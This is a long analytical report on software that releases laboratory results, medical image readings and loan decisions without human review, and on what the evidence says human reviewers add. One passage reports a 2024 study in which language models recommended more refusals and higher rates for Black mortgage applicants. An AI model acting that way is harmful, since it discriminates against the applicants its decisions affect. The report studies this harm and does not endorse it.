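The same kind of error can hide a dangerous result. If a patient's true potassium is 2.8 and potassium leaks from the blood cells on the way to the laboratory, the analyser may report 3.9. *Pseudonormokalemia case report* notes that doctors pay attention to abnormal results and find it harder to suspect a normal one. A limit check also flags only abnormal values, so the software will release the 3.9 unless the haemolysis index or an earlier result reveals the problem.

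### Two swapped tubes that the software releases

Suppose a nurse takes blood from two patients on the same ward and swaps the labels on their tubes. Both patients have normal results. The table shows the data the software receives for patient A, with the limits from Bellvitge.

| Test | A's previous result | New result under A's name (B's blood) | Change | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium, mmol/L | 4.1 | 4.4 | +7% | −19% to +22% |
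| Sodium, mmol/L | 140 | 138 | −1% | −4% to +4% |
| Creatinine, µmol/L | 80 | 92 | +15% | −25% to +40% |
| Albumin, g/L | 42 | 39 | −7% | −17% to +21% |
| Glucose, mmol/L | 5.2 | 5.9 | +13% | −37% to +68% |

The flags, controls and indices show no problem with any result, because the analyser is working and both samples are in good condition. The consistency checks also pass, because all five results come from one person. If B's previous results were close to the new ones, the report under B's name will pass too, and the software will release both reports.

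Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, cite an estimate that about one sample in 1,000 contains the wrong patient's blood. They think the true figure is probably higher, since many cases go unreported.

A delta check works best on a test whose results stay steady in one person but differ widely between people. Creatinine fits that description better than potassium. When Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro tried their delta check limits on 12 mislabelled samples, the creatinine check caught 10 and the potassium check caught six. Checking potassium, creatinine, albumin, glucose and haemoglobin together caught all 12, along with 31 samples contaminated by intravenous fluid. But the laboratory's staff had already noticed something wrong with all 43 samples, so a swap like the one in the table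 would probably never have entered the study.

A human reviewer might also have missed the error. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control*, a review of error detection in laboratories, describes an experiment by Farrell in which 50 laboratory professionals looked for simulated swaps. Half of the cases were swaps, so guessing would have been about 50% accurate. The professionals were 77.8% accurate, while eight machine-learning models scored between 86.5% and 92.1%. The models could combine small changes in several tests, whereas an ordinary delta check is applied to each test separately.

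Real swaps are much rarer, so most of a model's alarms in daily use could still be false. Sürmeli and colleagues note that barcode systems can prevent swaps but that cost has limited their adoption.

Results from diluted samples can also look plausible. If intravenous fluid gets into a blood sample, the haemoglobin reading falls, and the patient may appear to need a transfusion. *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* estimates that contamination affected about 2% of the sets of three successive inpatient blood counts it examined. It links contaminated counts to 2,376 transfusions at two institutions in 2024 that may have been unnecessary, though other clinical reasons could have justified some of them. The study relied on a model trained partly on simulated contamination.

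### How much the software releases

Over five working days at Siriraj, the rules passed 95% of chemistry tests, 85% of coagulation (clotting) tests, 42% of urine microscopy and 39% of haematology tests, which are mostly blood counts. Only 65% of requests passed in full.

A request for several tests is less likely to pass than any one of its tests, because a single failure stops the whole request. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* describes a laboratory where, in July 2017, each of four tests passed between 92% and 94% of the time, but only 78% of samples passed all four. If the tests had failed independently, 75% of samples would have passed. A laboratory that counts single tests will therefore report a higher release rate than one that counts samples, even with the same rules.

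Haematology has lower automatic release rates partly because a person can usefully check a held result. An analyser counts and classifies blood cells, but it can misidentify a clump of platelets or an abnormal white cell. A technologist can spread the blood on a glass slide and examine it. *Customized middleware experience in a tertiary care hospital hematology laboratory* cites published release rates for blood counts of between 63% and 81%, so 39% is low even for this field.

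The Iowa laboratory raised the share of blood counts it released without a specialist from 87.8% to 93.5%, partly by changing one threshold. Its analyser flagged samples in which immature white cells, a possible sign of leukaemia, made up at least 2% of the white cells. Starks and colleagues reviewed 570 samples, all from one month, that had only this flag and a share below 5%. Any more worrying immature cells they found had already shown up in the patient's earlier tests, so the laboratory raised the threshold to 5%. It also switched to a more reliable method of counting platelets.

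That was a reasonable decision, but finding no misses in 570 samples is still compatible with a true rate of about one in 190. The laboratory expected the change to release about 6,840 such samples a year, so up to about 36 of them could contain a new finding.

Many laboratories release far fewer results automatically, or do not use autoverification at all. *General position of Croatian medical biochemistry laboratories on autovalidation*, by Rimac, Jokic and colleagues, reports a June 2019 survey in which only 13 of 121 laboratories used it. Seven of the 13 released between 20% and 50% of results automatically, and one released more than 90%.

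### What the validation studies measured

Before Siriraj let the software release results, five experienced technologists reviewed 500 past requests, and the researchers compared their decisions with the software's. When fewer than four technologists agreed with the software, four pathologists made the final decision. The software held every report the reviewers would have held, a sensitivity of 100%, and released 77.6% of the reports they considered sound.

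The 100% rests on eight reports. With so few, the true sensitivity could be as low as 63% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). The specificity is more reliable, because it comes from 382 of 492 sound reports. The rules also held the other 110, so a technologist working through the held reports would have found only about one in 15 that needed attention. (The paper prints its labels for true positives and true negatives the wrong way round, but it calculates both percentages correctly.)

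Small validation studies are common. In the Croatian survey, eight of the 15 laboratories that gave a number had used fewer than 500 samples. If one sample in a hundred is faulty, 500 samples contain about five faulty ones.

The rules tested in *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results*, by Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić, would have released 198,879 of 246,579 results. Seven specialists objected to 45 of those releases, or about one in 4,400. These count as "false positives" in the study because release is treated as the positive result. The specialists also disagreed with 2,057 of the decisions to hold a result.

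Like the VALAB evaluation, both studies measure agreement with human reviewers, so they would probably count two swapped tubes with normal results as correctly released.

Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026), in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, used a more demanding comparison, judging blood counts at another Thai hospital mainly by whether a manual examination of the white cells agreed with the analyser. In a test set of 12,641 counts, the hospital's existing rules had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 46%. About one in ten of the counts that passed should have gone to a person. In most of these, the manual examination and the analyser disagreed about the proportions of different white cells, and many of the disagreements may have made no difference to treatment. Even so, the result shows how much sensitivity depends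 on what the researchers accept as the right answer.

Nuanin and colleagues also timed the manual review that the software replaced. Technologists spent an average of seven seconds on each request, which contained about nine results. That is enough time to notice an obviously wrong number, but hardly enough to compare every result with the patient's history. Automating the work saved about three quarters of a full-time job, and the average time from receiving a sample to reporting the result fell from 54.2 to 52.4 minutes.

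Reported errors fell from seven in a month to one, out of roughly 850,000 tests each month, though the laboratory could count only errors that someone noticed.

### Rules that people can read and models that they cannot

When a rule holds the potassium result of 7.0, a technologist can see that it did so because the change was 71% and the limit was 22%. If laboratory staff think the limit is too wide, they can change it and test the new one. No one is likely to remember all 25,487 rules, but anyone can look up the rule that stopped a particular report.

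Some laboratories are trying models that learn from past decisions instead. In the Thai blood-count study, the best model had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81%, both higher than those of the hospital's rules. It combined the analyser's flags with dozens of measurements, many of which never appear on the patient's report. The researchers could show which flags influenced the model most overall, but that is less specific than identifying the limit a particular sample exceeded.

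Such a model can score well overall and still miss many invalid reports. The review that describes Farrell's experiment also covers work by Wang and colleagues, whose first models scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well they separated valid from invalid reports. Yet at the threshold used, those models missed between 44% and 68% of the invalid reports, because the training data contained too few of them. After the researchers added more data, including artificial examples of invalid reports, and combined three models, the system missed 0.4%.

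A model can also reveal mistakes by the people whose decisions it was trained on. In another study in the same review, Demirci and colleagues compared a neural network with specialists checking results in real time. The specialists later re-examined the disputed results without time pressure and agreed that 127 of the results they had accepted were invalid.

Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026), in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, describe a system that passed 88% of reports with a false-negative rate of 0.62% when tested in a working laboratory. They caution that most research on AI in clinical chemistry still relies on past data or tests at a single institution.

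Image software depends much more heavily on learned models. A retinal photograph consists of millions of pixels, and no one could write a limit for each. Developers instead train a neural network on images that specialists have labelled, adjusting its many internal values until its answers match the labels. Some systems first look for recognisable signs of disease, such as small bleeds, which makes their findings easier to check. But a doctor cannot read the network's calculations the way a technologist can read a delta limit, so the evidence for releasing its results has to come from testing it on patients.

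### Images and slides that no specialist sees

In four kinds of image reading, regulators have allowed software to complete some cases without a specialist. The permissions differ in which images the software can handle alone.

| Image | Product and permission | What a specialist need not see |
|---|---|---|
| Cervical slides | AutoPap Primary Screening System, US approval in 1998 | Up to 25% of slides |
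| Retinal photographs | IDx-DR, US authorisation in 2018 | Any photograph that the software can grade |
| Chest X-rays | ChestLink, European CE mark in 2022 | X-rays that the software classes as normal |
| Skin lesions | DERM, European CE mark for autonomous use in 2025 | Lesions that the software classes as benign |

Laboratories first released results without human review in cervical screening. A technologist used to search every smear under a microscope for abnormal cells, although most smears had none. In the 1990s, several companies built machines to help. PAPNET picked out the most suspicious cells and displayed them for a person to judge. AutoPap ranked the slides and let the laboratory file those least likely to be abnormal, up to a quarter of the total, without human review. Technologists examined the rest, and some slides they considered normal got a second look because the machine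 had ranked them as more suspicious.

AutoPap, which later became FocalPoint, matters less now that many screening programmes, including England's, test for human papillomavirus first and examine cells only when the virus is present, so most women in those programmes no longer have a slide to be read.

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is allowed to do more, but for a narrower group of patients, adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. Staff in a primary-care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software checks whether the pictures are clear enough. It then either recommends an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. American clinics have used it in routine care, and the US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared competing products, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS. A negative result means only that the software found no more than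 mild diabetic eye disease. It does not rule out glaucoma or other conditions that an eye doctor might have noticed.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has to exclude every kind of abnormality that a radiologist would be expected to report before it can report a chest X-ray as normal. It leaves any X-ray it is unsure about to a radiologist. Oxipit proposes that a hospital first run ChestLink on old X-rays to see how many it could safely report, then have radiologists check its new reports, and only then let it issue reports alone. The CE mark allows Oxipit to sell ChestLink for this use in the European Union but not in the United States, and it does not show how many hospitals let it report alone.

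DERM, software made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses close-up photographs of moles and other marks that a family doctor has referred as possible skin cancer. If it classes a lesion as benign, the hospital can discharge the patient without a dermatologist looking at the picture. Hospitals in England's National Health Service use it. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the service, supported its use for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. The software assesses only photographed lesions, so it would miss a melanoma elsewhere on the patient's skin.

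## Measuring what underwriters add to automated lending decisions

Most studies of autoverification compare the software with the opinions of human reviewers. Researchers can test mortgage decisions more rigorously by checking whether borrowers repay their loans. If underwriters catch bad loans that software would approve, defaults should rise when lenders stop using underwriters.

Measuring what underwriters add requires comparing similar applicants, only some of whom had to go through a person. A rule that requires human review above a cutoff can make this comparison possible, since a borrower whose debt payments take 44% of income is hardly different from one at 43%. Comparing all loans approved by people with all loans approved by software would be misleading, because lenders let software finish the easy applications and send the difficult ones to underwriters. Loans approved by underwriters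 may therefore default more often even if the underwriters judge every file well.

Approvals matter as much as defaults in measuring what underwriters add, because an underwriter who refuses everyone will never approve a bad loan. If a lender drops the review and makes more loans without the default rate rising, the review was mostly turning away borrowers as good as those it approved. A rise in the default rate means the underwriters were turning away some borrowers who were more likely to default.

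### The FHA drops a review requirement

The best natural experiment comes from the FHA. From April 2013, its TOTAL scorecard referred every applicant with a credit score below 620 and a debt-to-income ratio above 43% to an underwriter, regardless of the rest of the application. In August 2016 the FHA lifted this requirement, and TOTAL could accept such applicants again. Gao, Yi and Zhang, in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, used the change to measure the effect of the compulsory review. The FHA used the same version of the scorecard before and after, so the main difference was whether a person had to underwrite the file.

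The 2013 rule had little effect at first because lenders made few FHA loans to borrowers with scores below 620. In August 2015 the FHA changed how it evaluated lenders, which made these loans more practical. Gao and colleagues therefore compared the year before August 2016 with the year after. Their records came from Ginnie Mae, the government corporation that guarantees securities backed by FHA loans, and covered nearly all FHA lending. They kept only fixed-rate loans for buying single-family homes.

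Before the change, 8% to 9% of loans to borrowers with credit scores below 620 had debt ratios above 43%. That share rose to 23% within two months and to nearly 37% after five months. The share did not jump among borrowers with scores above 620, whom the rule had never covered.

Some of these people would have borrowed anyway. Under the old rule, an unusual number of loans had a ratio of exactly 43%, since a slightly smaller loan could keep an application away from the underwriter. Once the rule had gone, some borrowers simply took larger loans. To separate them from borrowers who would otherwise have had no loan, Gao and colleagues estimated how many loans lenders would have made at each debt ratio if the rule had stayed:

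expected low-score share after = low-score share before + (high-score share after − high-score share before)

Each share is the number of loans at one debt ratio divided by the number at ratios up to 35%, where the rule change had no visible effect. Suppose that for every 100 low-score loans at ratios up to 35%, lenders used to make 5 at a ratio of 45%. If the same measure for high-score borrowers rose from 20 to 22, low-score loans would be expected to rise by 2 as well, to 7. If lenders actually made 15, the rule change accounts for the other 8. Some of those 8 borrowers may have moved up from a ratio of 43%, leaving a matching shortfall there. Adding up the differences between actual and expected loans at every ratio above 35% cancels out these moves.

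By this method, the change increased the number of loans to borrowers with credit scores below 620 by 10.3% and raised their average debt ratio by about 1.3 percentage points. Gao and colleagues found no significant effect when they ran the same calculation around August 2015, a year when the review requirement did not change.

### Whether the extra loans went bad

Gao and colleagues counted a loan as delinquent if the borrower fell 90 days behind within two years. About 14% of loans to borrowers with low scores and high debt ratios became delinquent, compared with 6% of all loans, so the data contained many bad loans. The researchers compared the change in delinquency among low-score borrowers with the change among high-score borrowers, above and below the 43% debt ratio. They found no statistically significant increase, and most of the estimates were slightly negative. The result held when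 they followed loans for up to five years, counted shorter payment delays, or looked only at the counties where unemployment had risen most.

These comparisons hold the credit score and debt ratio constant. The FHA still took on more risk overall, because it now insured more borrowers with high debt ratios, who default more often. Gao and colleagues estimate that the change raised the average delinquency rate on FHA loans by 1.61%, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point. The FHA could cover the cost by adding 0.0182% a year to its insurance premium, about $36 on a $200,000 loan. Safer borrowers would then pay part of the cost.

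When underwriters had to review these files, they do not seem to have picked better borrowers than the software did from applicants with similar scores and debts. But the change in August 2016 removed the underwriter only from files that the software was ready to accept. A person still reviewed applicants whom the software did not approve, as Gao and colleagues (2023) explain in an early version of the study, so the study does not test lending without underwriters. Lenders also still had to check borrowers' documents, such as payslips, so the result does not support dropping those checks.

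It is harder to say how much of the 10.3% reflects underwriters' judgement. Manual underwriting can take several weeks. Lenders also worried that if a loan defaulted, the FHA would find an underwriting mistake and make them pay for it. Approval by the FHA's own software gave them some protection. A lender that avoids manual underwriting for these reasons will turn away borrowers whom its own underwriters might have approved.

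Several of the findings fit this explanation. Gao and colleagues expected banks to worry more about regulators than other lenders did, and banks increased their lending to low-score borrowers by 16%, compared with 11% at other lenders. A shortage of underwriters is a weaker explanation, because lending grew more where lenders had a smaller rush of applications. Most of the new high-debt lending came from existing lenders, and refusal rates fell even within individual lenders.

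Wallace (2024), in a conference discussion of *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, praised the design but doubted that the data could fully separate the effect of the rule change from those of the scorecard and other influences. The data lacked details such as fees, and lenders may charge some groups more than others. Since the FHA did not change the scorecard in 2016, the scorecard can't by itself explain the sudden jump in lending. But how well TOTAL did compared with underwriters depends on how good that version was, so a lender with a worse model could get a different result.

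Wallace also stressed that the main beneficiaries were White borrowers. Gao and colleagues repeated their estimate for different groups of borrowers below 620:

| Group | Increase in loans |
|---|---|
| All | 10.3% |
| White (non-Hispanic) | about 11% |
| Hispanic | about 11% |
| Black | 1.4%, not statistically significant |
| Higher income for the area | 13.6% |
| Lower income for the area | 3.8% |

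Delinquency did not rise significantly in any of these groups. Using a model of how borrowers choose their loans, Gao and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap between White and Black borrowers to approvals and the rest to demand, perhaps because Black borrowers had less cash or less information about the change. That split depends on the model's assumptions. The simpler finding is that removing the compulsory review helped Black borrowers very little, though they rely heavily on FHA loans.

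### The 2019 tightening and the current rule

The FHA partly reversed the change in March 2019. It adjusted TOTAL because of concerns about riskier loans, including cash-out refinancing and loans with high debt ratios, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *FHA Scorecard on High DTI, Low Credit Score Loans* (2019). Brooks (2019), in *Manual Underwriting for Higher-Risk FHA Loans*, reported that lenders again had to manually underwrite applicants with both low credit scores and high debt ratios. The FHA did not bring back the whole 2013 rule, and Gao and colleagues describe the new criteria as aimed especially at borrowers with several risk factors.

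Analysts quoted in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher-Risk Loans in Peril Under FHA's Revised Policy* (2019) expected that many of the loans sent to manual underwriting would never get FHA insurance. But Gao and colleagues found that the 2019 change had only a small effect on the number of loans to borrowers with credit scores below 620 and debt ratios above 43%. HUD's current summary of TOTAL gives no credit score or debt ratio that triggers a referral to manual underwriting, so it is unclear from the summary whether the 2019 criteria still apply.

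A referral helps the applicant only if the lender will underwrite the file manually. FCM TPO's *FHA Overlays* (2026), one lender's rules for FHA loans, allows borrowers with scores from 580 to 619 and debt ratios up to 55% if the software approves them, but it offers manual underwriting only to borrowers with scores of 620 or more. If TOTAL refers an applicant with a score of 600, this lender will turn the applicant away without the human review that HUD describes. Gao and colleagues' finding offers no reassurance about this arrangement, because under the policy they studied, people still handled the files that the software did not approve.

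### Car loans during the pandemic

Lending software learns from past loans, so it may do badly when those loans are a poor guide to new ones. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, tested this with American car loans made between 2018 and 2022. Car lenders use their own software rather than a common standard like Desktop Underwriter, but their public loan data, unlike mortgage data, shows whether software or a person approved each loan.

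At two lenders, Nissan and Volkswagen, the use of software jumped at certain credit scores. At Nissan, the share of loans that software approved was 16 percentage points higher just above a score of 720 than just below it. Borrowers on either side were otherwise similar, so Khoei used these jumps to compare software with people. Defaults did not differ significantly before the pandemic. Among loans made after it began, the automated ones did worse.

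Khoei also compared lenders that relied almost entirely on software with lenders that used both software and underwriters. After the pandemic began, defaults rose more at the automated lenders.

| Time since the loan | Extra defaults on automated loans, Nissan and Volkswagen | Average default rate in that sample | Extra defaults at fully automated lenders | Average default rate, all lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
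| 12 months | 3.6 points | 0.3% | 1.2 points | 1.2% |
| 24 months | 9.1 points | 1.4% | 1.9 points | 2.9% |
| 36 months | 14.3 points | 2.7% | 2.6 points | 4.7% |

The Nissan and Volkswagen estimates are hard to believe. An extra 14.3 percentage points would mean that about one in seven of the automated loans in question defaulted, compared with only 2.7% of loans in the sample. The method can produce such large estimates because, after Khoei's adjustments, crossing a cutoff changed who made the decision for fewer than one borrower in ten. It attributes the whole difference in defaults to those few borrowers, so a small error in the difference becomes a large error in the estimate. The comparison between lenders gives more believable estimates, but the lenders may have differed in ways other than their use of underwriters.

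Khoei's explanation is that underwriters adapted faster, realising that government relief had temporarily inflated credit scores and anticipating layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit hardest. The data do not record what the underwriters were thinking, but compared with automated loans, manually underwritten loans became smaller and shorter and covered less of the car's value. That looks like caution, though managers could have told underwriters to be stricter with everyone. In that case, stricter limits in the software might have achieved some of the same benefit.

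The underwriters' advantage was also temporary. It narrowed when Khoei followed the loans for longer, probably because lenders had updated their models with repayment data from the pandemic. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters to shift work to, and lenders that did have them reduced the automated share of their loans by only 2.6 percentage points. Khoei suggests the reduction was small because existing underwriters had little spare time and new ones took too long to train.

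Gao and colleagues' five-year follow-up also extended into the pandemic, and they found no extra delinquency. This does not contradict Khoei's finding, which concerns who chose better borrowers after the pandemic began. Lenders had approved the mortgages in Gao and colleagues' study years earlier, in good times, so that study tested whether those borrowers coped with the shock.

In normal times, underwriters may do worst on the loans that seem to need human review most. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2024) reports a randomised experiment in car lending, so differences between applicants should not explain the result. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans. Underwriters did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans, but their results were much worse on risky and complicated ones. The researchers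 point to people's limited ability to analyse complex problems and to conflicts of interest between underwriters and the lender.

Khoei found the opposite during the pandemic, when the extra defaults at automated lenders were concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low scores or large loans relative to the car's value. The two studies support keeping some underwriters in reserve for a crisis more than they support giving underwriters all the difficult files every day, though the evidence for a reserve comes mostly from one shock in one market. Gao and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Tobias Berg in which human risk managers identified risky borrowers in mortgage lending, so software does not always outperform people in ordinary conditions.

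### Race, refusals and prices

Another argument for removing underwriters is that they may treat some applicants unfairly. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace, 2022) compared traditional lenders with "fintech" lenders, which take applications online and rely on algorithms. An early version of the study covered five million accepted and 3.7 million rejected applications from 2007 to 2015 (Poets&Quants, 2019).

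The study uses the way Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge for risk. They guarantee the loans they buy and price that guarantee using a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the loan amount divided by the house's value). Two borrowers in the same cell of the grid carry the same charge for credit risk, so if one pays a higher interest rate, the lender can't justify the difference by the risk of default.

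In the early version, fintech lenders did not reject Black and Latino applicants more often than comparable white applicants. They charged Black and Latino borrowers higher rates, but the extra charge was about 40% smaller than at traditional lenders. The published version was less favourable to algorithms. The extra charge was similar at both kinds of lender for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and lower at fintech lenders only for FHA loans.

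Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, studied refusals using data that included the automated underwriting system's recommendation for each applicant. The software does not consider race, so its recommendation is a useful check on the lender's decision. Lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants much more often than white applicants, but differences in credit scores, debts and other risk factors explained most of the gap. The remaining gap was 1 to 2 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that risk factors missing from their data explained at least some of it.

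The two studies seem to disagree mostly because they measure different things. Bartlett and colleagues count any price difference that credit risk does not justify, whatever the reason for it. Bhutta and colleagues ask whether lenders refused some applicants whom they would have approved if the applicants had been white. A lender can approve a borrower and still charge too much, especially if it expects that borrower not to compare offers. Automating the approval might reduce refusals based on race, but it does not affect the price if the lender sets that separately.

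Lending models that do not use race or gender as inputs can still inadvertently favour some groups, as Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) note in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, a study of loans from a large US fintech platform. Bouyamourn and Tolbert analysed 431,551 mortgage applications and found that disparities in data quality were associated with more refusals and higher rates for Black borrowers. This does not prove that poor data caused the refusals. If poor data did cause them, replacing the underwriter with software would not help, because both would start from the same record.

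Language models raise a different problem because they can learn racial associations from their training text. In 2024, researchers at Lehigh University gave several models data from real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Telling the models to avoid bias removed much of the gap.

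Those models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about a model that a lender might choose in 2026. The method is still useful because a lender can run pairs of applications that differ only in race through its own model before using it. This test would show whether race affects the recommendation, but not whether the model can distinguish good loans from bad ones.

### Borrowers whom the averages hide

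The strongest case for human discretion concerns borrowers who are too unusual to have much effect on an average. Someone without a credit score may have paid rent on time for years, and an underwriter can put together a credit history from other records. A self-employed borrower with an uneven income can explain how they intend to repay. Khoei gives the example of a borrower whose old bankruptcy still lowers their credit score, although their finances have recovered. An underwriter may also be stricter than the software, for example by questioning an income that seems too high for the borrower's job.

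FHA underwriters have limited discretion in these cases. The standard limits in manual underwriting are 31% of income for housing costs and 43% for all debts. According to *FHA Manual Underwriting Mortgage Guidelines*, a guide from the mortgage company Gustan Cho Associates, a borrower with a credit score of at least 580 may exceed these limits by documenting financial strengths called compensating factors, but HUD recognises only specific ones. Lenders can set stricter rules. Above the standard limits, FCM TPO requires savings equal to three months of housing payments and restricts how sharply the borrower's housing costs can rise.

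Credit reports can also be wrong. Suppose a report includes a car loan that belongs to someone else with a similar name. The borrower's debt ratio will be too high, and if the other person has missed payments, the credit score will be too low. The software will accept both figures. An underwriter who asks about the loan may discover the mistake and have the borrower get it corrected. The software might then approve the application without the underwriter having to use discretion.

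A study like Gao and colleagues' could easily miss this work. If one applicant in 200 had a seriously wrong credit report and underwriters caught the error and approved every one of them, this would add loans for only 0.5% of applicants. A change that small is hard to detect next to an increase of 10.3%, though it matters a great deal to the people who get a mortgage. To measure this work, a lender would have to record each time an underwriter departed from the software's recommendation, what the underwriter had found, and whether the borrower repaid.

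## Measuring what specialists add to automated image reading

Lenders can eventually tell from loan payments whether underwriters were catching bad loans, but hospitals get no such regular feedback on radiologists. If software reports a chest X-ray as normal and no radiologist looks at it, a small tumour can go unnoticed for months. Measuring what radiologists contribute therefore requires collecting evidence deliberately, preferably while radiologists are still reading the images.

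### Three study designs

The easiest design is a retrospective comparison, in which researchers run the software on old images and compare its answers with the original reports, a fresh reading by experts, or the patients' later diagnoses. Imperial College London describes one that used 115,973 mammograms taken by five NHS screening services in 2015 and 2016, with 39 months of follow-up. The software, as second reader, detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader detected 7.54.

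Such a study puts no patient at risk, but nobody acts on the software's answers, whereas in real screening a radiologist may look at the spot the software marked, decide that it is harmless and send the woman home. The choice of images can also limit the result. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran software on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women who had all later developed interval cancers. Because the sample included no healthy women, the study can show how many of those cancers the software might have caught, but not how many healthy women it would have recalled for tests.

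In a silent trial, the software runs on new images as they arrive, but its answers do not affect care, and radiologists read every image as usual. Researchers then check what the radiologists found in the images that the software would have cleared. This tests the software on a hospital's current patients and equipment, so it is a good final check before the hospital lets the software release reports without a radiologist. But because radiologists still read every image, the trial can't show how they would read the remaining images if the software took away the easy ones, or whether a doctor on the ward would question a normal report that no radiologist had written.

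A randomised trial assigns patients by chance either to the usual reading or to a reading with fewer people, and follows both groups. Of the three designs, only this one can show what happens to patients when a reader is actually missing. It needs many patients because missed cancers are rare. Some screening programmes have introduced software without randomising anyone, as in Germany (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*), so the women whose mammograms were read with the software may differ from the others.

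Researchers have used the strongest study design to test software that replaces one of two radiologists. The evidence on replacing the only radiologist, as with chest X-rays, comes mainly from old images and from silent trials, in which the software's results don't affect patient care.

### Old chest X-rays from Denmark

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested software on X-rays of 1,529 adults from four hospitals around Copenhagen. The software was ChestLink, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. Specialists in chest imaging, who did not know the software's answers, decided which X-rays were normal.

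ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%), but only 7.8% of all the X-rays, because most were abnormal. It also cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. Only one of those 10 had a critical finding, a faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man, and the hospital's radiologist had also called that X-ray normal.

The radiologists' original reports identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 99.1% for ChestLink, and 93.5% of the critical ones, compared with 99.8%. These comparisons are not quite fair to the radiologists. The specialists counted even trivial abnormalities, such as slight wear in the spine, which a radiologist may see but not mention. ChestLink also achieved its high sensitivity by referring more than nine in ten X-rays to a person, and a radiologist who called that many abnormal would miss very little too.

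The same group's next study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), addressed both problems. The researchers included 1,961 patients and ignored trivial abnormalities, and the radiologists' sensitivity was 87.2%. They also tested a commercial program at several release thresholds, from very cautious to less cautious. The last column below is calculated from the sensitivities they reported.

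| Sensitivity of the software | Normal X-rays cleared, out of 730 | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake, out of 1,231 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | about 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | about 12 |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | about 25 |

Plesner and his co-authors then set the software to match the radiologists' sensitivity, so that the software and the radiologists each missed 158 abnormal X-rays. A chest radiologist graded every miss without knowing whether the software or a radiologist had made it. "Critical" meant roughly that he would have phoned the patient's doctor at once, checked that the doctor already knew, or called for another scan.

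| Seriousness of the missed finding | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

The software made about twice as many critical misses as radiologists at the same sensitivity. Plesner attributes this to radiologists taking the patient's situation into account, which the software does not do, in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). He concludes that software has to be more sensitive than radiologists to be as safe. In this study, the software made no more critical misses than the radiologists once its sensitivity reached 95.4%.

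One case shows how much the sensitivity setting matters. A 67-year-old woman had a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lining of the lung, and the radiologist sent her for a CT scan. The software would have cleared her X-ray at 98.0% sensitivity but not at 99.0%. The radiologists also missed some abnormalities, including enlarged lymph nodes in a 30-year-old woman that the software caught at every setting.

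The two studies are not fully independent, because both used X-rays from four Danish hospitals in January 2020 and some patients may appear in both. Specialists also determined the correct answers by looking at X-rays, so an X-ray counted as normal if its tumour was too faint for any of them to see.

The share of X-rays that software can clear depends heavily on the patients, so a hospital can't use the percentages from the 2023 Danish study to forecast its own savings. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023) reports that the share in that study was 11.6% among outpatients. Software could clear far more in routine check-ups, where *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of abnormal X-rays at between 1% and 20%.

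### A silent trial in five NHS hospitals

For *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (2026), Storey, Chung and colleagues ran a commercial program, Annalise CXR Enterprise, alongside normal care at five NHS hospital sites for a year. It processed 63,083 chest X-rays and classed 12,422 (20%) as normal. Measured against the radiologists' reports, it had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 35%.

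To handle the large number of reports, the researchers used a language-processing program to label each one as normal or abnormal. It labelled the radiologist's report abnormal for roughly 750 of the X-rays that the image-reading software called normal, but 412 of those labels were wrong, and the researchers excluded these cases. Experts reviewed the remaining disagreements and found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly subtle findings or ones that overlapped with other structures in the image.

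Storey and colleagues report that the software missed significant findings in 0.05% of X-rays (31 of 63,083). But a radiologist would still have read the 50,661 X-rays that the software called abnormal. Among the other 12,422, which nobody would have read, the rate is about one in 400. The second figure is the relevant one for a hospital deciding whether to let the software report alone, because the hospital would save about 400 readings for each significant finding missed.

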